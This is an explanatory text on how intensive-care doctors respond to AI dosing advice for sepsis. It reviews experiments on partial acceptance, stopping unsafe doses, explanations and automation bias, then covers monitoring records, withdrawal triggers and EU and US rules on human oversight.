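A doctor who has read a summary of a policy's tendencies still has to decide what to do with each recommendation. When software only advises, that decision is the last safeguard. Experiments suggest that doctors reject most recommendations for extreme doses. They are less likely to notice moderate errors that always go in the same direction. They also often follow only part of a recommendation, which can lead to a treatment that neither they nor the policy would have chosen.

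### Following part of the advice

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while deciding how to treat four past patients with sepsis. The advice came from a version of the AI Clinician rebuilt on newer records. The researchers deliberately chose moments when it disagreed with clinicians' most common choice. Each participant treated one patient without advice and three with it. They fell into four groups:

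| Response | Clinicians | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | Kept to their own plan every time |
| Negotiate | 12 | Weighed each part of the advice separately |
| Consider | 3 | Either followed the advice or overrode it |
| Trust | 2 | Followed at least part of the advice every time |

When participants could see the advice, their choices matched it on both fluid and vasopressor in about 42% of decisions. Choices made without seeing it would have matched 33% of the time. If a hospital reported 42% acceptance, much of that agreement would therefore have happened without the advice.

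The advice may also have influenced decisions that did not match it. Agreement with the majority choice of senior doctors was 63% without advice and 50% with it. Yet only one in six of the advised decisions that differed from the majority choice fully matched the advice. The study was small, and these differences were not statistically significant.

The negotiators often agreed with the advice on one treatment but not the other. This matters because a Q-value applies to a combination of treatments. Suppose the doctors of the imaginary woman with pneumonia plan to give 500 mL of fluid and 0.05 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine. The policy recommends replacing some of the fluid with more norepinephrine, for a total of 200 mL and 0.15 µg/kg/min. If the doctors accept the lower fluid dose but refuse the extra norepinephrine, she gets 200 mL and 0.05 µg/kg/min. This is less treatment than under either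 plan, and neither the doctors nor the policy had selected that combination as best.

### Improving on poor advice

Partly accepting a recommendation can also help. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment with 228 American critical-care physicians. Each physician decided how to treat four to six difficult cases, one of them without AI advice. Five specialists had already rated every treatment option.

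The advice came from a model that finds 100 similar moments in past patients' care and favours the treatment with the lowest mortality. Although the model does not use reinforcement learning, small samples and confounding can distort its recommendations in the same way. In an off-policy evaluation on 6,928 past patients, its recommendations scored higher than clinicians' treatment overall, but not in most of the complex groups.

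| What physicians saw | Chose a top-rated treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three kinds of advice produced a statistically significant change from unaided decisions. But physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than they would have by always following it. They also did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid.

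Physicians followed some poor advice. They chose the exact treatment recommended 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% when unaided, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. It helped that they tended to choose a neighbouring treatment, one step away from the recommendation on one of the two drugs. They did this in 38.8% of decisions when the advice was poor, compared with 25.5% when unaided. When the advice was good, they did it less often than when unaided. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a surprising recommendation led physicians to reassess the patient and then move only part of the way towards it. Physicians tended to accept the fluid part of the recommendation and adjust the vasopressor part.

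Warnings could also mislead physicians. When the list of treatments to avoid wrongly included good ones, physicians chose the listed treatments 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% when unaided.

The specialists' ratings are a substitute for patient outcomes, and the physicians worked through written cases online. The ratings also combine errors of too much and too little treatment, so they do not show which kind of recommendation physicians are better at resisting.

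### Stopping unsafe doses

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested 38 intensive-care physicians in a more realistic setting, a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician prescribed fluid and norepinephrine for six patients, saw a recommendation and then prescribed again. They also said whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give the recommended doses automatically.

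The researchers wrote the six recommendations themselves, making four safe and two extreme overdoses or underdoses. Physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The 92% figure for unsafe advice in the study's abstract also includes cases where physicians only asked for a senior opinion. A senior doctor would probably have stopped the dose, but the experiment did not test this.

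A third of the advice in this experiment was unsafe, which would be far too much for a system in use. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe and doctors stopped advice at the rates seen in the experiment, they would stop about 42 unsafe recommendations and miss eight. They would also stop about 276 safe ones, which would make up 87% of their refusals. A high refusal rate alone therefore shows neither that the policy is dangerous nor that supervision is working.

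Doctors who reject a recommended dose can still be influenced by it. Vasopressor prescriptions changed by an average of 0.08 µg/kg/min after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. The unsafe doses were further from what doctors had planned, which left more room for change. The doctors who changed their prescriptions most also tended to ask for senior help, which suggests that a second opinion is a useful part of the safeguard. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion 70% of the time and senior doctors 28%.

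In one of the two unsafe cases each physician saw, the nurse then tried up to three times, following a script, to change the physician's mind. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe advice to accepting it.

Extreme doses are the easiest errors to see. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their strict definition of unsafe advice may have overstated how well physicians stop it. A policy that adds 0.04 µg/kg/min of vasopressor for nearly every patient would be much harder to catch. The first vasopressor doses chosen by 19 of these physicians differed from the group average by 0.04 µg/kg/min on average, so an excess of that size would look like ordinary disagreement between doctors.

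### Whether explanations help

Explanations could help doctors catch less obvious errors, but the evidence for this is weak. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, gave 86 intensive-care doctors 16 written cases each. For each case, doctors saw either no advice, other doctors' doses, a dose from the AI Clinician, or that dose with a list of the measurements that had most influenced it.

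The AI's advice shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 mL per hour without an explanation and 85 mL per hour with one. It shifted vasopressor prescriptions by 0.05 µg/kg/min in both cases. Neither doctors' stated view of how useful the explanations were nor their attitude to AI predicted how closely they followed the advice.

Like an agreement score, these average shifts don't show direction. But the study found that doctors' prescriptions became more varied when the suggested dose was above what they usually gave, and more alike when it was below. One possible reason is that doses cannot go below zero, which leaves less room for doctors to disagree about a low dose. If the same thing happens on a ward, an aggressive policy could make a patient's treatment depend more on which doctor is on duty.

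In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) counted how often each physician's gaze settled on different parts of the simulated ward. The eye-tracking glasses recorded usable data for 19 physicians. The AI screen drew an average of 962 of these fixations when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. The screen showed four explanations, including the measurements that mattered most and the predicted change in mortality. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice.

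The researchers concluded that explanations did not appear to protect physicians from unsafe advice. But the increase from 75 to 94 is 25%, and the study was too small to tell whether it was due to chance. The result is therefore weak evidence that physicians ignore explanations, though it gives no reason to rely on them. Physicians also did not look more at the chart or the monitor after unsafe advice than after safe advice, so they were not checking the patient's data to find out what was wrong.

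### Advice that is wrong in a consistent direction

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors who use a system repeatedly notice a consistent error from patients' outcomes. Doctors recruited online saw 60 patients with an invented disease, one at a time, each with an AI label of high or low sensitivity to an invented drug. They decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The drug's effectiveness was the same in both groups, so the labels were meaningless.

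| | Drug that works (105 doctors) | Useless drug (118 doctors) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| Treated, "high sensitivity" | 89% | 78% |
| Treated, "low sensitivity" | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "high" (0–100) | 70 | 68 |
| Rated effectiveness, "low" (0–100) | 51 | 47 |

The correct ratings were 50 for the first drug and 0 for the second. Doctors in both experiments treated the "high sensitivity" patients far more often and still believed the labels after 60 outcomes.

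With the drug that worked, following the labels also produced misleading evidence. At the treatment rates in the table, about 65% of "high sensitivity" patients would recover but only 48% of the others, because fewer of the others received the drug. A doctor would have to compare treated patients across the two groups to see that the label was wrong. If a policy withheld a useful drug from some group, doctors could miss the error in the same way, because those patients would do badly and seem beyond help.

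The task was artificial in that doctors had no examination findings or medical history and were not told whether the AI had been validated. Vinas and colleagues accept that following the labels may have been reasonable given so little information. In practice, a doctor can also watch a patient's blood pressure respond to norepinephrine. But the effect of an extra 0.04 µg/kg/min on survival would be much harder to see than the effect of a drug that raises recovery from 20% to 70%.

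AI advice can also influence doctors indirectly in real care, through their patients. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) randomly offered some patients at a Chinese hospital access to a chatbot before they saw their doctor, in an experiment covering more than 10,000 visits. The chatbot usually attached warnings to medicines but recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it, but the offer reduced the share of visits with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share with a test by 2.7 points, from 23%. Treatment moved in the direction of the advice even though doctors made every final decision. The effects were concentrated among doctors who said they were open to patients' input. Chen and colleagues do not claim that patients were better or worse off overall, since some of the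 missing prescriptions may have been unnecessary.

Studies of diagnosis suggest that neither experience nor training fully protects doctors from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a trial of 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. Those who could consult a chatbot with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who could consult an error-free one.

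Some clinicians over-rely on AI advice, but others do not. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a pilot study in which participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. It also cites a study of 223 dermatologists who relied little on AI advice and followed it more when it was correct. Hospitals therefore need to measure how their own staff respond to AI advice.

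### How balanced advice can lower the average dose

Zhao calls the policy and the clinicians who use it a joint human–AI policy. Its tendency can differ from that of the software alone. If doctors either accept the advice in full or keep to their own plan, the average change in dose is

Σ (share of cases) × (advised change) × (share accepted)

Suppose a policy advises 0.10 µg/kg/min more norepinephrine than doctors had planned in 30% of cases, 0.10 less in another 30%, and no change in the rest. Doctors worry about high doses, so they accept 40% of the increases and 90% of the decreases:

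| Advice | Share of cases | Accepted | Effect on average dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 more | 30% | 40% | +0.012 |
| No change | 40% | – | 0 |
| 0.10 less | 30% | 90% | −0.027 |
| All | 100% | | −0.015 |

The policy's recommendations are balanced, so an audit of them would show no overall tendency, but using them lowers the average dose by 0.015 µg/kg/min. If the policy was right about the increases, doctors would also be leaving 18% of cases undertreated (60% of 30%).

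Selective acceptance can also hide a policy's tendency. If the policy advised increases in 45% of cases and decreases in 20%, its average advice would be 0.025 higher than the doctors' plans. With the same acceptance rates, accepted increases would raise the average dose by 0.018 and accepted decreases would lower it by 0.018. The average would stay the same, although 36% of cases would get a different dose from the one their doctors had planned. The hospital should therefore repeat the calculation for each drug and severity group.

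Doctors who negotiate don't fit neatly into "accepted" or "refused". Festor and colleagues measured influence in their simulation as

(final dose − initial dose) / (recommended dose − initial dose)

A doctor who planned 0.10, saw a recommendation of 0.20 and gave 0.15 has an influence score of 0.5. Multiplying each advised change by its influence score gives the actual change in dose. An estimate of the policy's value from past records doesn't account for how doctors respond to recommendations, because it assumes that every patient receives the recommended treatment.

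### What to record in use

To calculate these effects, a hospital needs more than a count of accepted recommendations. Zhao recommends recording how the system presents its advice, how clinicians override it, how long they take and when they refer the decision to someone else. For a dosing policy, a useful record would include:

| Item | What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Dose before and after the filter, data support and software version | A change in the policy's tendency |
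| Initial plan | The dose the doctor intended before seeing the advice, in a random sample of cases | How much agreement would have happened anyway |
| Action taken | The dose the patient received, and when | Partial or delayed acceptance |
| Direction of override | More or less than recommended, for each drug | Selective acceptance |
| Reason | Examination finding, other illness, treatment goal, faulty data or other | Information missing from the model |
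| Response time | Time from seeing the advice to deciding | Hasty acceptance, or advice that arrives too late |
| Outcome | Blood pressure, complications and survival | Possible harm |

Giving an initial plan takes extra work, but the 33% baseline in the think-aloud study shows why it matters. To limit that work, the software can prompt for a plan in perhaps one case in 20. Doctors seldom write their reasons in the notes, so the software should let them record a reason with a tap or two and add a comment if they wish.

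Patients whose doctors override the advice may differ from other patients, so higher mortality after overrides would not show that the doctors were wrong. The outcomes in this table are mainly useful for finding individual cases to investigate.

The records can also mislead anyone who retrains the policy. Once clinicians follow its advice, their doses partly reflect the policy. A new version trained on those doses would seem to agree more closely with clinicians even if neither the policy nor the clinicians' decisions had improved. Developers should mark which decisions followed advice and keep a comparison group of decisions made without it.

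### When to review or withdraw the advice

The hospital should agree on triggers before launch and name someone with the authority to switch the system off. These thresholds are examples, and each hospital would need to set its own:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Advice may have contributed to serious harm, or a forbidden dose reached the screen | Switch off the advice until the cause is clear |
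| The average dose in a patient group changes by more than 0.03 µg/kg/min after launch | Review within a week, and withdraw the advice for that group if there is no good clinical reason |
| Acceptance of increases and decreases differs by more than 20 percentage points | Calculate the combined effect on dose and read a sample of refusals |
| Doctors override more than half of the advice in a group, mostly in one direction | Pause advice for that group and look for missing information |
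| Doctors accept nearly everything within a few seconds | Test them on simulated cases that include errors |
| The software, the monitors or a treatment guideline changes | Return to silent running before showing advice again |

These triggers can go off by chance when there are few cases. If doctors accept 20 of 50 recommended increases, the 95% interval for the true acceptance rate runs from about 26% to 54%, and it would be wider if most of the decisions came from two or three doctors. Reviewers should collect more cases before acting on a difference in acceptance rates, but they should respond to a serious injury without waiting for statistical significance.

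Low override rates need as much attention as high ones. They could mean that the advice is good, that doctors have stopped checking it, or that it rarely differs from what they would have done. Doctors' initial plans and response times can help distinguish these explanations.

### Knowing which way a policy leans

Doctors may not discover a policy's consistent tendency from their own patients, so it makes sense to tell them about it. None of the experiments above tested whether this helps. It probably depends on how consistent the tendency is and what doctors do with the information.

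The imaginary hospital's sepsis policy recommended an average of 0.06 µg/kg/min more norepinephrine than usual for patients with SOFA scores of 8 or above. A doctor might respond by subtracting 0.06 from every recommendation in that group. But most of that excess came from the doses with few similar cases behind them:

| Doses in the sicker group | Excess before correction | After subtracting 0.06 |
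|---|---|---|
| Few similar cases (30%) | +0.13 | +0.07 |
| More similar cases (70%) | +0.03 | −0.03 |
| All | +0.06 | 0 |

The average now matches usual care, but the doctor has overcorrected most doses and undercorrected the least reliable ones. If the extra 0.03 was helping patients, the correction also removed that benefit.

Doctors can overcorrect for other reasons too. The run-time filter had already reduced the average excess in this group from 0.09 to 0.06, so a doctor who remembered the older figure would subtract too much. The same would happen if developers fixed the tendency in a new version and nobody told the staff. A doctor who has heard that a policy is aggressive might also refuse a high dose for a patient who needs it.

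It is safer to use the tendency as a reason to check something specific. In the think-aloud study, 11 of the 24 clinicians said they would want more bedside information, such as an ultrasound scan or the response to raising the patient's legs, which can show whether fluid is likely to help. If a policy is known to recommend too little fluid for some patients, the doctor could use such a check to find out whether this patient is one of them. If the tendency is a consistent error of known size, developers should correct it in the software and test the new version instead of asking every doctor to adjust for it.

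### What the law asks of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limitations, interpret its output, override that output, decide not to use the system, and stop it safely. The article mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

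The EU AI Act treats AI medical devices as high-risk if EU device law requires an outside body to assess them, which would normally include software that recommends vasopressor doses. If an audit has found that a policy recommends too much vasopressor for the sickest patients, doctors arguably need to understand that limitation under Article 14, though they do not have to understand every calculation.

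These duties do not yet apply. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The new date is August 2, 2028, for AI in products already subject to EU safety law, including medical devices, and December 2, 2027, for a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes triage of emergency patients. Existing medical-device law applies in the meantime.

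In the United States, the software may not count as a medical device, because the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision-support software from the definition. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), nonbinding guidance issued on January 29 to replace a version from earlier that month.

Software must meet four criteria to qualify for the exclusion. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the fourth is that the software should enable professionals to "independently review the basis for the recommendations", so that they are not meant to rely primarily on those recommendations when deciding how to treat a patient. The National Law Review reports that the FDA will also consider the urgency of the decision and the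 software's level of automation when judging whether this review is possible.

A neural-network policy for septic shock would have difficulty meeting this criterion. A doctor can check the patient's blood pressure and the guideline within minutes, but cannot check a Q-value learned from thousands of other patients. A small decision tree that lists the evidence for each branch would be easier to review. Software that fails the criterion is not banned, but the FDA can regulate it as a medical device.

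Both laws mainly concern what a system lets people understand and do. Even with a clear explanation and an override button, doctors might accept most recommended decreases and refuse most increases. A hospital would need records of how doctors respond to the advice to detect this pattern.
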